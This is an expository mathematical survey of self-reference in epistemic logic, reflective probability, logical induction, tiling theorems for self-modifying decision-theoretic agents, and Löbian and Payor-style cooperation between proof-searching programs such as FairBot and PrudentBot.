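The standard logic of belief, KD45, has the last three ingredients and an axiom that the agent does not believe contradictions, ¬B⊥. Adding self-reference makes it inconsistent. ¬B⊥ is equivalent to B⊥ → ⊥, so necessitation gives B(B⊥ → ⊥). Löb's theorem then gives B⊥, which contradicts the axiom. The usual logics of knowledge, S4 and S5, also become inconsistent. They include the truth axiom, Kφ → φ, so necessitation and Löb's theorem yield Kφ for every φ. S5 does not list positive introspection as an axiom, but it follows from the truth axiom and negative introspection, the principle that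 an agent who does not know something knows that it does not know it.

One could avoid the collapse by denying that these languages contain self-referential sentences. Ahrenbach considers this unrealistic because people can understand such sentences, and because game theorists already use a kind of self-reference to define common knowledge. They say φ is common knowledge if φ is true and everyone knows that φ is common knowledge. The second reason is weaker, because ψ appears in the antecedent of a conditional in Löb's sentence ψ ↔ (Bψ → φ), and the definition of common knowledge has nothing comparable.

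Ahrenbach keeps distribution, necessitation, the truth axiom for knowledge and consistency for belief, but drops both positive and negative introspection. One of his logics instead requires that an agent that believes φ not believe that it fails to know φ (Bφ → ¬B¬Kφ). A weaker variant requires only that the agent not *know* that it fails to know φ.

He uses a model with two worlds to show that Löb's theorem is no longer derivable for belief. An arrow leads from w to v, and v has an arrow only to itself. Let p be false at v. Then Bp is false at v, so Bp → p is true there. Therefore B(Bp → p) is true at w, but Bp is false at w.

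This rules out one way of deriving a contradiction, but another still works for knowledge. Montague's theorem requires only truth and necessitation, not distribution or introspection. A sentence γ equivalent to ¬Kγ, "the agent does not know this", therefore makes Ahrenbach's logics inconsistent, and by his own standard a logic for reflective agents must allow such sentences.

The belief operator B is consistent with a sentence β equivalent to ¬Bβ, but the model above can't contain such a sentence. β can have no truth value at v, because v has an arrow only to itself. In a model with two worlds whose arrows lead only to each other, β can be true at one and false at the other. Dropping introspection is enough to make that belief operator consistent with β, but a reflective agent's knowledge operator must also lose the truth axiom or necessitation.

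## Self-trust in degrees of probability

Tarski's theorem rules out a truth predicate for a whole language within that language, but a reasoner who uses probabilities may be able to work with something weaker. In 2013 Paul Christiano, Eliezer Yudkowsky, Marcello Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász replaced the truth predicate with a function that assigns a probability to every sentence, including sentences about the function itself. MIRI's *Early draft of naturalistic reflection paper* (2013) called the result a "loophole" in Tarski's theorem.

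### The reflection principle

Let T be a consistent theory that contains PA, and add to its language a symbol for a probability function. Let P be a function, defined outside T, that assigns a number from 0 to 1 to each sentence of the larger language. P(φ) denotes the value of this function at φ, while P(⌜φ⌝) is an expression in the larger language that uses the new symbol. P is *coherent* if one can distribute a total weight of 1 over models of T so that P(φ) is always the weight of the models in which φ is true. A coherent P therefore assigns 1 to every theorem of T and 0 to every sentence that T refutes.

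Ideally, P(φ) would lie between a and b exactly when P assigns probability 1 to the sentence "a < P(⌜φ⌝) < b". *Walkthrough of “Definability of Truth in Probabilistic Logic”* shows that no coherent P can do this for every sentence φ. The diagonal lemma supplies a sentence G equivalent to "P(⌜G⌝) < 1". P(G) would have to be below 1 exactly when P assigned probability 1 to "P(⌜G⌝) < 1". Since that sentence is equivalent to G, P(G) would be below 1 exactly when it equaled 1, which is a contradiction.

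Christiano and his co-authors therefore kept only one direction.

**Reflection principle.** For every sentence φ and all rational numbers a and b, if a < P(φ) < b, then P(a < P(⌜φ⌝) < b) = 1.

A weaker form of the converse follows. If P assigns positive probability to a ≤ P(⌜φ⌝) ≤ b, then a ≤ P(φ) ≤ b. Otherwise P(φ) would be below a or above b, and by reflection P would assign probability 1 to that. P's information about each of its own values is therefore accurate to within any margin of error, but not exact.

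### The liar at one half

Let λ be a sentence equivalent to "my probability is below one half", that is, to P(⌜λ⌝) < ½.

- Suppose P(λ) < ½. By reflection, P gives probability 1 to "P(⌜λ⌝) < ½", which is equivalent to λ. So P(λ) = 1, a contradiction.
- Suppose P(λ) > ½. By reflection, P gives probability 1 to "P(⌜λ⌝) > ½", which implies ¬λ. So P(λ) = 0, another contradiction.
- Hence P(λ) = ½. Reflection now implies only that P is certain that P(⌜λ⌝) lies between ½ − ε and ½ + ε, for every positive rational ε.

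The last case is not contradictory, because none of these intervals settles whether the value is below ½. P assigns probability ½ to its value for λ being below ½, and probability ½ to its being ½ or more. A function with only the values 0 and 1 could not assign ½ to either, so λ rules out an ordinary truth predicate but not a probability function.

One can also keep exact self-knowledge and give up assigning every sentence a single probability. *How to express self-referential probability* does this by adapting Saul Kripke's construction for truth. Some sentences then receive only a range of probabilities, which for a problematic sentence may be the whole interval from 0 to 1.

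### Why such a function exists

The existence proof looks for a function that describes itself correctly among all the functions that describe some function correctly.

1. Consider the set of all coherent functions. Any average of two coherent functions is coherent, so the set is convex. It is also compact, if convergence means that the values converge for each sentence.
2. For each coherent P, let f(P) be the set of coherent functions Q that give probability 1 to every true statement "a < P(⌜φ⌝) < b" about P. The reflection principle holds for P exactly when P belongs to f(P).
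3. f(P) is never empty. T has no axioms about the new symbol, so some model of T makes all these statements true, and Q can put all its weight on that model. f(P) is also convex.
4. Suppose that functions Pₙ converge to P, and that functions Qₙ, each in f(Pₙ), converge to Q. If a < P(φ) < b, then a < Pₙ(φ) < b for all large n. So Qₙ gives the corresponding statement probability 1 for all large n, and so does Q. Hence Q is in f(P).
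5. By a version of Kakutani's fixed-point theorem, a map with these properties has some P that belongs to f(P).

Step 4 would fail with ≤ in place of <, because values outside an interval can converge to one of its endpoints. The proof therefore depends on the slack in the reflection principle.

The proof does not give a way to find P, and no program can compute one, even approximately. If a program could approximate every value to within ¼, it could answer "yes" to every theorem of T and "no" to every sentence that T refutes. Take a sentence δ equivalent to "the program answers no to δ". If the program answers yes, T verifies this by calculation and refutes δ, so the answer should have been no. If it answers no, T proves δ, so the answer should have been yes.

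### Certain of a falsehood

The sentence G is equivalent to P(⌜G⌝) < 1. If P(G) were below 1, then by the reflection principle P would assign probability 1 to P(⌜G⌝) < 1, and hence to G, which is a contradiction. So P(G) = 1, which makes G false. Every coherent P that satisfies the reflection principle therefore assigns probability 1 to a false sentence about itself.

By reflection, P also assigns probability 1 to P(⌜G⌝) > 1 − ε, for every positive rational ε. P therefore gives total probability 1 to models in which P(⌜G⌝) is less than 1 by an amount smaller than every positive rational. Such a value exists only in a nonstandard model. *Reflective probability distributions and standard models of arithmetic* concludes that P gives total probability 0 to the theories that describe the standard natural numbers and an ordinary real-valued function.

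The same post attributes this to countable additivity, the rule that infinitely many separate cases that can be listed in a sequence, each with probability 0, have total probability 0. Without the rule, a measure can satisfy a version of the reflection principle and put all its weight on standard theories, but the false belief remains because the measure still gives G probability 1. Similarly, PA + ¬Con(PA) proves that an inconsistency exists but refutes each candidate for one.

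### Why this does not certify a successor

A parent agent needs a general reason to rely on its successor's probabilities. If both use P, the natural candidate is the reflection principle, stated as a sentence about all φ, a and b. *Reflective probabilistic logic cannot assign positive probability to its own coherence* shows that a coherent P that satisfies the reflection principle must give probability 0 to the claim that P is coherent and satisfies the principle.

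If "coherent" includes giving T's theorems probability 1, G gives a quick proof that the claim of coherence and the general reflection principle together have probability 0. Suppose both are true in some model, along with G. Since G is true there, P(⌜G⌝) < 1, so by the reflection principle the sentence "P(⌜G⌝) < 1" has probability 1 in the model. T proves this sentence equivalent to G, so coherence gives P(⌜G⌝) = 1, a contradiction. Therefore no model makes all three true, and since G has probability 1, the other two together have probability 0.

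That rules out the appealing plan of starting with a small probability for one's own reliability and increasing it by conditioning. In the comments on the post, one reader asks about a general principle that allows a fixed error ε. The person replying recalls a proof by Christiano that this is impossible if ε is small enough, but adds that someone should check the details.

The procrastination paradox also arises in probabilistic logic, and MIRI's *New paper* (2014) mentions a technical report on it by Fallenstein. If each agent presses the button exactly when P assigns a probability below 1 to a later agent pressing it, the earlier argument about reflective oracles applies with P in place of the oracle. At every stage, P assigns probability 1 to a later agent pressing the button, but no agent ever presses it.

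Yudkowsky did not claim to have removed the Löbian obstacle. His announcement, *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic*, says that this would first require a computable version of the theory and a worked example of a self-modifying agent that uses it.

### Where Löb's argument breaks

Stuart Armstrong asked in 2013 whether Löb's theorem still holds for probabilistic belief. Here □ₐφ means P(⌜φ⌝) ≥ 1 − a, so a is the amount of doubt. Derivability condition 3 becomes weaker in this setting. If □ₐφ holds, the system is almost certain of □ₐ₊ᵦφ for each b > 0, but not necessarily of □ₐφ itself. This is because the reflection principle concerns open intervals, so if P(φ) is exactly 1 − a, the system can be sure only that the value exceeds 1 − a − b for each b > 0.

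Suppose that the system proves □ₐφ → φ, and choose b < a. Let ψ be a sentence equivalent to □ᵦψ → φ, as in the original proof.

1. Suppose that ψ has probability at least 1 − d, where d < b.
2. By the weakened condition 3, the system is almost certain that ψ has probability at least 1 − b.
3. From this and the equivalence for ψ, it follows that φ has probability at least 1 − a, if d and the other errors are small enough.
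4. By the hypothesis, φ holds.

The system has now proved that φ follows if ψ has probability at least 1 − d. To prove ψ, it would have to prove that φ follows if ψ has probability at least 1 − b. This condition is weaker because d is always smaller than b, so the first result does not imply the second, and the proof cannot continue.

Armstrong also gave a direct counterexample. Suppose the system proves that the probabilities of a sentence and its negation add up to 1. It proves ¬⊥, so it proves that ¬⊥ has probability above ½ and that ⊥ has probability below ½. It therefore refutes "⊥ has probability at least ½", and so it proves the conditional "if ⊥ has probability at least ½, then ⊥". If Löb's theorem held for "has probability at least ½", the system would then prove ⊥, which a consistent system cannot do.

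This is a modest kind of self-trust. The system assigns a low probability to a contradiction because its rules for probability require it, not because its axioms have been checked. PA's proof of its own consistency in Rosser's sense was uninformative for a similar reason.

The system also cannot prove □ₐφ → φ for every φ. If it proves a sentence, it also proves that the sentence has probability at least 1 − a, for any a > 0. By Montague's theorem, this rule and the full schema are enough to derive a contradiction. An agent can therefore avoid Löb's theorem and still be unable to treat high probability as truth in general. It may do better to ask how probable φ is *given* that a later version of itself finds φ probable.

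### Logical induction

A coherent P gives every theorem probability 1, however long its shortest proof is. Real reasoners are not logically omniscient. Someone who has not computed a distant digit of π may reasonably give each possible digit a probability of one tenth, although PA proves which digit is correct.

Scott Garrabrant and colleagues introduced logical induction in 2016 to model this kind of uncertainty. A logical inductor is a program that publishes prices between 0 and 1 for sentences each day, while another program gradually lists the theorems of a theory T. Traders can buy and sell shares at these prices, and a share in φ pays 1 if φ is true and 0 if it is false. Until the listed theorems settle whether φ is true, a trader's shares have a possible value under each assignment of truth values that those theorems allow.

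The inductor's only criterion is that no trader that chooses its trades in polynomial time can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount. Garrabrant and his colleagues gave an algorithm that meets this criterion, but it is far too slow for practical use.

The criterion implies a form of self-trust. For each day n, suitably efficient computations select a sentence φₙ, a threshold pₙ and a later day f(n). Roughly, conditional on its day-f(n) probability for φₙ exceeding pₙ, the inductor on day n assigns φₙ a probability of at least pₙ.

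The exact statement replaces "will exceed pₙ" with a weight w. This weight is 0 if the later price is at most pₙ, 1 if it is at least pₙ + δ, and rises steadily in between. Let 1(φₙ) be 1 if φₙ is true and 0 otherwise, and let Eₙ be the inductor's expectation on day n. Then

Eₙ(1(φₙ) · w) ≥ pₙ · Eₙ(w) − eₙ,

where the error eₙ tends to 0 as n increases.

This holds because a trader could profit if the left side kept falling short by some fixed margin. The trader would buy shares in φₙ weighted by w on day n and sell them on day f(n), when w is positive only if φₙ costs more than pₙ. Repeating this trade often enough would bring unlimited profits.

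The gradual weight matters for self-referential sentences. Let χₙ be equivalent to "the price of χₙ on day f(n) is at most ½". If that price is above ½, χₙ is false, so with a sharp cutoff the inductor would have to give χₙ probability 0, not ½. The gradual weight avoids this conflict because the price of χₙ on day f(n) approaches ½, so for a fixed δ the weight w approaches 0 and both sides of the inequality become small.

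Delay helps in two ways. First, the price on day f(n) is the result of a finite computation, so the list of theorems eventually includes a proof of what it was, and the traders who bet on it get paid. Second, the inequality holds only in the limit. It can fail on any finite number of days, with no date by which the failures have to stop, so the inductor never has to prove today that its next judgement will be sound.

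Self-trust of this kind relates an inductor's current probabilities to its later ones, not to truth in the standard model. An inductor that learns the theorems of PA + ¬Con(PA) trusts its later probabilities in the same sense as one that learns the theorems of PA, although the first theory is unsound. For sentences that T neither proves nor refutes, the probabilities converge to values strictly between 0 and 1. An inductor for PA therefore never approaches certainty about Con(PA), though as n increases it does approach certainty that PA has no proof of a contradiction with at most n symbols.

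### Agents that choose by expected utility

Trusting later beliefs differs from approving later actions. In *Understanding Trust*, Demski and colleagues examine when an agent that maximises expected utility does not want to rewrite itself. They use updateless decision theory (UDT), which Wei Dai proposed in 2009. An updateless agent chooses the action it would have wanted to commit to before it observed anything.

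In the standard example, a perfect predictor tosses a fair coin. On heads, the predictor asks the agent for $10. On tails, the predictor pays the agent $100, but only if the agent would have handed over the $10 on heads. An agent that updates on seeing heads refuses to pay. Before the toss, it would have preferred to be an agent that pays, so it has a reason to modify itself. An updateless agent pays and has no such reason.

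In the model, a *policy* assigns an action to each observation, and some actions change what the policy does at other observations. Every such self-modifying action has a counterpart that looks the same from outside but leaves the policy unchanged, as when a robot only pretends to solder its own circuits. Removing all self-modification from a policy π in this way gives its *effective policy* eff(π), which produces the same outward behaviour.

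In UDT 1.1, a later version of Dai's theory, the agent chooses a whole policy at once, picking the one with the highest expected utility under its initial beliefs. The tiling theorem for UDT 1.1 needs one assumption, *policy fairness*, under which policies with the same effective policy have the same expected utility.

**Theorem.** Given policy fairness, UDT 1.1 does not strictly prefer any self-modifying policy to all those without self-modification.

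*Proof.* Let π be a self-modifying policy. Its effective policy contains no self-modification, so eff(eff(π)) = eff(π). By policy fairness, π and eff(π) have the same expected utility. So π is not strictly better than every policy without self-modification.

Demski and colleagues call this result "not very satisfying". A single calculation fixes the entire policy, so no decision depends on trusting another. The Vingean principle requires an agent to trust choices it cannot work out in advance, but this agent makes no such choices.

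UDT 1.0, the original version, chooses an action separately for each observation, so it matters whether the agent trusts itself. Choosing separately also creates coordination problems. Suppose an agent presses a red or a green button, forgets its choice and then chooses again, knowing that this is the second time. It gets $10 for pressing green twice, $5 for pressing red twice and nothing otherwise. If it expects to press red at the other stage, red is the better choice now, even though pressing green twice would pay more. Such an agent might want to turn itself into a UDT 1.1 agent.

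The theorem for UDT 1.0 excludes these cases with a *policy coordination* assumption. Under this assumption, if some policy is at least as good overall as the agent's own, then at each observation the agent rates that policy's action at least as highly as its own. Together with policy fairness, this implies that the agent never strictly prefers a self-modifying action. If it did, its effective policy would be just as good overall, so by policy coordination the agent would rate the effective policy's action, which modifies nothing, at least as highly. The result depends almost entirely on policy coordination. Demski and colleagues object that the agent trusts itself only because of a "bold and unjustifiable assumption" that its own decisions are good.

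### Trust without predicting the choice

A further theorem for UDT 1.0 comes closer to the Vingean principle. It considers actions that change the policy at exactly one other observation and cannot force further self-modification. Call the present observation "here" and the other one "there". The value of an action is its expected utility, and the comparison runs as follows:

1. A self-modifying action here is worth as much as its look-alike, given that the policy already takes the forced action there. This is *fine-grained fairness*.
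2. That is at most the value of the best pair of actions, one for here and one for there, where the action here modifies nothing.
3. The value of the best pair is at most that of the best action here, given that the policy takes whatever action the best pair contains for there. This is *faith in joint argmax*.
4. The agent is certain that this action is also what UDT 1.0 would choose there by itself. This is *action coordination*.
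5. The agent is certain that it follows UDT 1.0, so it can drop the condition on its choice there. This is *knowledge of the decision procedure*.

The self-modifying action is therefore worth no more than the best ordinary action here. The agent only needs to know the rule it will use to choose at the other observation, not what it will do there.

Step 3 is the weak point because the agent must estimate the value of its future choice as highly as if it knew which action it would take. Demski and colleagues compare this to knowing how good one's next chess move will be before finding it, and say it almost violates the Vingean principle. They also consider the limit on self-modification severe. The proof also uses expectations about the agent's own expectations. Christiano's probabilistic logic could make sense of these, but no one can compute it, so the improved theorem would remain somewhat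 unrealistic.

All these theorems rely on the agent's own beliefs. They show that it sees no advantage in changing itself, but it could still be badly mistaken about the world. They also rule out only a strict preference for self-modification, so an indifferent agent might still modify itself.

### From ideal agents to learning ones

A more realistic theorem would replace the ideal probabilities with those of a logical inductor. But an updateless agent judges its actions by its initial beliefs, and an inductor's early probabilities can be almost arbitrary. Demski and colleagues want the agent to use what it learns later when that helps. In one version of the coin problem, the agent first sees some tosses of a coin with an unknown bias. If the predictor considers only what the agent would do after seeing those tosses, the agent should pay only if the estimated probability of heads is below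 10/11. If the predictor averages over all the tosses the agent might have seen, the agent should pay regardless. It isn't yet clear how to get the same behaviour from an agent whose evidence consists of further computation.

Another problem is that a learning agent's policy should depend on its full state of belief, but a sentence describing all of an inductor's prices on a given day is much longer than any sentence it has priced so far. Sam Eisenstat proposed adding constraints on the prices of these long sentences so that each day's change in prices counts as an ordinary Bayesian update. The paper conjectures that this and further constraints will allow a better tiling theorem.

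In *Seeking Collaborators*, a call for people to work on tiling, Demski also reports a limited tiling result by Eisenstat for agents based on logical induction. In the discussion, Demski says he has lost interest in the Löbian approach because probabilistic results seem strong enough and the solutions they need are less suspicious. He still expects reasoning like Löb's to matter for cooperation, perhaps with Payor's lemma in place of Löb's theorem.

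Demski's focus has since moved away from perfecting decision theory. In a profile for the MATS research programme, he describes a model with two logical inductors that update in the ordinary way. One represents human scientific and philosophical progress and the other the progress of AI, and the open question is when the first should trust the second. The self-trust theorem does not settle this, because it covers only an inductor's trust in its own later prices.

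## Programs that cooperate by proof

Löb's theorem was an obstacle for agents that must trust their successors, but it can also be used as a rule of inference that lets anyone who can prove □φ → φ conclude φ. A programmer can write programs for which this conditional is true by design.

The programs play a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma, in which two players each choose once whether to cooperate (C) or defect (D). Each cell gives the row player's payoff first.

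| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **Defect** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

A player gets one unit more by defecting, whatever the other player does, so two players who reason this way get 1 each instead of 2. This changes if the players are programs that receive each other's source code before acting. In 1988, J. V. Howard described a program that cooperates exactly when its opponent's code is identical to its own, and Moshe Tennenholtz studied such programs again in 2004. Two copies cooperate, and no opponent can take advantage of them, but if someone adds a comment to one copy, both defect.

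A program could instead run its opponent's code to see what the opponent does, but two programs that do this to each other never finish. *Math for AI Safety* (Levine 2026) mentions one remedy, which is to skip the simulation a small fraction of the time and just act. Another is to replace simulation with proof.

### FairBot against itself

Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014), in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, study a program called FairBot (FB), which cooperates with an opponent X exactly when PA proves that X cooperates with FairBot. Write [X(Y)] for the arithmetical sentence "X cooperates with Y". For every X, PA proves

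[FB(X)] ↔ □[X(FB)].

FairBot's definition mentions FairBot, which the diagonal lemma allows.

A FairBot cooperates only if it finds a proof that its opponent cooperates. When two FairBots play each other, it is not obvious whether they cooperate, because neither seems able to go first. In *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, Critch (2016) reports asking dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists a version of this question. All of them got it wrong at first, as he had.

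The two programs cooperate. Substituting FB for X in the definition gives □[FB(FB)] → [FB(FB)], so by Löb's theorem PA proves [FB(FB)], and this is the proof both programs search for. Vladimir Slepnev found this argument.

The result doesn't depend on the two programs being the same. Suppose two versions of FairBot are written in different languages. Let A be "the first FairBot cooperates with the second" and B be "the second FairBot cooperates with the first".

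1. PA proves □B → A and □A → B, from the two definitions.
2. □(A ∧ B) implies both □A and □B.
3. So PA proves □(A ∧ B) → A ∧ B.
4. By Löb's theorem, PA proves A ∧ B.

The two programs can use different theories. A FairBot that searches for proofs in PA + ¬Con(PA) cooperates with one that searches in PA + Con(PA), even though these theories contradict each other, because every proof in PA is also a proof in both.

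Mutual cooperation and mutual defection both fit the description "each does what the other does". Which one occurs depends on the action that requires a proof. FairBot needs a proof to cooperate and otherwise defects. CupodBot, short for "cooperate unless proof of defection", needs a proof to defect and otherwise cooperates. If d is the sentence "CupodBot defects against CupodBot", then PA proves □d → d, so by Löb's theorem it proves d, and two CupodBots defect. They therefore do worse than two FairBots, even though CupodBot cooperates by default.

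### What protects FairBot

A program is *unexploitable* if it never cooperates with an opponent that defects against it. FairBot cooperates only when PA proves that the opponent cooperates with it, so FairBot is unexploitable if PA is sound.

FairBot relies on this soundness without proving it. The claim "if FairBot cooperates with X, then X cooperates with FairBot" is equivalent to □[X(FB)] → [X(FB)], an instance of the reflection schema. By Löb's theorem, PA proves this claim only for opponents that it can prove cooperate with FairBot. For DefectBot, which always defects, the claim is equivalent to Con(PA), so PA cannot prove that FairBot defects against DefectBot. FairBot's designers know that it does, because they trust PA.

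FairBot can be exploited if it searches for proofs in a theory that is consistent but unsound. Suppose it uses T = PA + ¬Con(PA), and its opponent cooperates if and only if PA proves a contradiction. T proves that the opponent cooperates, so FairBot cooperates, but the opponent defects because PA proves no contradiction. Two FairBots that use T still cooperate with each other, since the argument for mutual cooperation relies only on the derivability conditions and the programs' definitions.

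The opponent in this example has to search through infinitely many proofs. Consistency is enough for any opponent that always halts, because T can verify that opponent's action by calculation, and a consistent T cannot also prove that the opponent acts otherwise.

### Modal agents

FairBot's behaviour follows from a single modal formula, and Barasz and colleagues use this to define a whole class of programs. X is a *modal agent* if, for every opponent Z, PA proves an equivalence

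[X(Z)] ↔ φ([Z(X)], [Z(Y₁)], …, [Z(Yₙ)]),

where φ is a modal formula with all its letters inside boxes, and Y₁, …, Yₙ are simpler modal agents defined earlier. An agent that refers to no others has rank 0.

Because the letters occur only inside boxes, GL's fixed-point theorem applies and gives, for any two modal agents X and Y, a formula without letters that PA proves equivalent to "X cooperates with Y". *Payorian cooperation is easy with Kripke frames* (2026) describes the set-up as a one-shot version of Robert Axelrod's tournaments in which the players receive a description of each other's behaviour in GL. Modal agents respond to this description and not to the code itself. The program that checks for an identical copy is not a modal agent, because it treats two programs differently even when PA proves that they always act alike.

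FairBot cooperates with CooperateBot (CB), which cooperates with everyone, and so scores 2 when it could have scored 3 by defecting. Barasz and colleagues consider this a fault, and they use the example of a cold to answer the feeling that it is a virtue. Someone with a cold would rather stay at home than infect other people. The virus could mutate and make the patient ill enough to need a hospital, where it might spread further, but it almost certainly won't. The virus is formally a CooperateBot, yet nobody feels obliged to return its cooperation by going out and infecting friends.

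Their alternative is PrudentBot (PB). It cooperates with X if PA proves that X cooperates with PrudentBot *and* PA + Con(PA) proves that X defects against DefectBot:

[PB(X)] ↔ □[X(PB)] ∧ □(¬□⊥ → ¬[X(DB)]).

The second condition tests whether X can tell a cooperator from a defector.

### The outcomes, level by level

We can compute each match from rank 0 upwards, as with GL's fixed points. A letterless formula □A is true at rank n exactly when A is true at every lower rank.

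| Action | Rank 0 | Rank 1 | Rank 2 and above | Equivalent formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FB against CB | C | C | C | ⊤ |
| FB against DB | C | D | D | □⊥ |
| FB against FB | C | C | C | ⊤ |
| FB against PB | C | C | C | ⊤ |
| PB against CB | C | C | D | □□⊥ |
| PB against DB | C | D | D | □⊥ |
| PB against FB | C | C | C | ⊤ |
| PB against PB | C | C | C | ⊤ |

Against DefectBot, FairBot's formula is □[DB(FB)], which reduces to □⊥ and holds only at rank 0. PrudentBot's first condition also becomes □⊥, and its second condition holds at every rank.

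When PrudentBot meets FairBot, its second condition is □(¬□⊥ → ¬[FB(DB)]). The row just computed shows that [FB(DB)] is equivalent to □⊥, so the formula inside the box reduces to a tautology. The second condition therefore holds, and each program cooperates if the other provably does. Both cooperation sentences are true at rank 0, where every boxed formula is true, and hence at every rank above. The same argument shows that PrudentBot cooperates with itself.

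Against CooperateBot, the first condition holds trivially. The second becomes □(¬□⊥ → ⊥), which is equivalent to □□⊥ and true only at ranks 0 and 1.

The column for high ranks gives the programs' real actions. For PrudentBot against CooperateBot, [PB(CB)] is false at every world of every GL frame where □□⊥ is false, so PA proves ¬□□⊥ → ¬[PB(CB)]. Since PA is sound, ¬□□⊥ is true, and PrudentBot defects. PA does not prove ¬[PB(CB)] itself, because the row contains a C. The same holds for every other defection in the table. PA does prove every cooperation in the table, because each of those rows has a C at every rank.

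The table also shows why PrudentBot needs the stronger theory for its second check. A variant that used PA there would check □¬[X(DB)]. When X is FairBot or the variant itself, this condition becomes □¬□⊥, which is equivalent to □⊥ and fails above rank 0, so the variant would defect against FairBot and against its own copies.

PrudentBot cooperates with FairBot and defects against CooperateBot, but its formula has to mention DefectBot. A rank-0 agent, whose formula mentions no other agents, cannot do the same if its cooperation with FairBot is provable in PA. Suppose PA proves that such an agent X cooperates with FairBot. Then PA also proves that this cooperation is provable, and hence that FairBot cooperates with X, just as CooperateBot does. X's formula depends only on what PA proves about how the opponent acts towards X, so X cooperates with CooperateBot as well.

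PrudentBot is not the best possible modal agent, and there may be no best one. It does badly against TrollBot, which cooperates only with programs that provably cooperate with DefectBot. Other opponents cooperate only at high ranks. Barasz and colleagues state, without printing the proof, that any modal agent that defects against DefectBot fails to reach mutual cooperation with such an opponent if that rank is high enough. They don't expect to meet a TrollBot in practice, but they have no formal criterion that excludes it.

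### Searches that end

FairBot as defined above is a formula. A program that carried out its search would never defect, because it would search forever if no proof existed. Critch therefore considers FairBotₖ, which searches only proofs of at most k symbols and defects if none shows that its opponent cooperates.

Löb's theorem does not cover this case because it shows only that a proof exists. The proof that FairBotₖ cooperates with itself might be longer than k symbols, and increasing k changes the sentence to be proved. Here □ₖφ means "φ has a proof of at most k symbols" (in the earlier section on reflection, the subscript indicated a fragment of PA).

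**Parametric bounded Löb's theorem.** Let p(k) be a formula, and let f be a computable function that grows fast enough. If PA proves "for all k, □_f(k) p(k) → p(k)", then there is a number k̂ such that PA proves "for all k > k̂, p(k)".

The proof follows Löb's, with a budget attached to every box.

1. The fixed point has a parameter: ψ(k) ↔ (□_g(k) ψ(k) → p(k)), where g grows more slowly than f.
2. Condition 2 adds lengths. Proofs of φ → ψ and φ with a and b symbols yield a proof of ψ with a + b + c symbols, for a constant c.
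3. Condition 3 becomes □ₖφ → □_E(k) □ₖφ. The function E measures how much longer it is to prove that a given proof is correct than to give the proof.
4. If f has room for these costs, Löb's argument yields ψ(k) for all large k at once, by one proof of some fixed length N.
5. To get ψ(k) for a particular k, one adds a line with k in it. In binary, k takes about log k digits, so the whole proof has a length of roughly 2N + log k. For large k that is below g(k).
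6. PA can verify step 5, so it proves □_g(k) ψ(k), and p(k) follows.

Step 5 depends on the parameter k because the length of a general proof stays the same however large k is, while the limit on proof length keeps growing. Let p(k) be the statement "FairBotₖ cooperates with itself" and let f(k) = k. A proof of p(k) with at most k symbols makes FairBotₖ cooperate, so the hypothesis holds, and two copies of FairBotₖ cooperate for every large enough k.

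Critch extends this to pairs of different programs with different search budgets. Both programs cooperate if each is written to cooperate whenever it finds a proof that the other will, and to search somewhat further when its opponent's code is longer.

He also considers an objection from causal reasoning. If two FairBots run on computers in separate rooms, the first has finished its proof by the time the second prints its answer, so the second could apparently print D and collect 3. But a program that would print D at that point is not FairBot, and the first program would have found no proof that the second cooperates. The same is true of any other program that would print D, so no opponent can get 3 from FairBot.

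Nobody knows how large k has to be. Critch argued that E is probably linear for practical proof systems but did not prove this for any particular system. Levine lists finding an explicit threshold as an open problem, and suggests starting with a weak system and two specific programs and tabulating the smallest k at which they cooperate. His statement of the problem refers to a "repaired" version of the cooperation argument, so some details of the 2016 proof may be unreliable. There is now a machine-checked proof for FairBotₖ against itself.

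### Payor's lemma

Critch (2023), in *Modal Fixpoint Cooperation without Löb's Theorem*, presents a lemma by James Payor that gives cooperation by a shorter route.

**Payor's lemma.** If PA proves □(□x → x) → x, then PA proves x.

| Line | Theorem of PA | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | x → (□x → x) | tautology |
| 2 | □x → □(□x → x) | conditions 1 and 2, from line 1 |
| 3 | □(□x → x) → x | hypothesis |
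| 4 | □x → x | lines 2 and 3 |
| 5 | □(□x → x) | condition 1, from line 4 |
| 6 | x | lines 3 and 5 |

Löb's theorem would give x directly from line 4. The proof of Payor's lemma derives x without condition 3 or the auxiliary sentence ψ. The programs still involve self-reference, because they have to refer to one another's code, but the proof needs no further self-referential sentence.

Critch applies Payor's lemma to a group of three agents, each with its own theory extending PA. Let E be "all three cooperate", and let □φ mean that all three theories prove φ. Each agent cooperates if its own theory proves □E → E, which says that all three will cooperate if all three theories prove that they will. Combining the three rules gives □(□E → E) → E, so by the lemma all three cooperate. Critch counts about 6 lines of logic for this argument, compared with 18 for one that also proves Löb's theorem.

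For ordinary provability, Payor's lemma is equivalent to Löb's theorem, because GL proves □(□x → x) ↔ □x, which makes the lemma's hypothesis equivalent to □x → x. The equivalence can fail for other readings of the box. For example, Payor's lemma holds for strong provability, ⊡x, but Löb's theorem does not. The lemma adds no new theorems in this case, because ⊡(⊡x → x) is already a theorem, so PA proves the lemma's hypothesis only if it already proves x.

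### The hope for a probabilistic version

Payor's lemma is of interest partly because it may have a probabilistic generalisation, according to LessWrong's encyclopedia entry *Payor's Lemma* (last edited in 2026). With such a generalisation, programs could cooperate while uncertain about each other.

Demski (2025) explains in *Comparing Payor & Löb* that Löb's theorem is a poor starting point because it equates trusting one's belief in x with believing x. With probabilities these differ, since one can be nearly sure that one's opinion of x is accurate while thinking x very unlikely. Cooperation through Löb's theorem can also depend on exactly which theory each agent uses, though this shouldn't matter much to an agent that considers both theories probably sound.

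□x can also mean "x has probability at least 1 − a". Payor's proof never uses condition 3, whose weakened form stopped Armstrong's attempt to carry over Löb's proof. Line 2 requires only that whatever x implies is at least as probable as x, which holds exactly, and line 5 requires only that theorems are probable. So the proof works in any system that can prove these two things about its own probabilities. LessWrong lists a 2023 post titled *Self-Referential Probabilistic Logic Admits the Payor's Lemma*.

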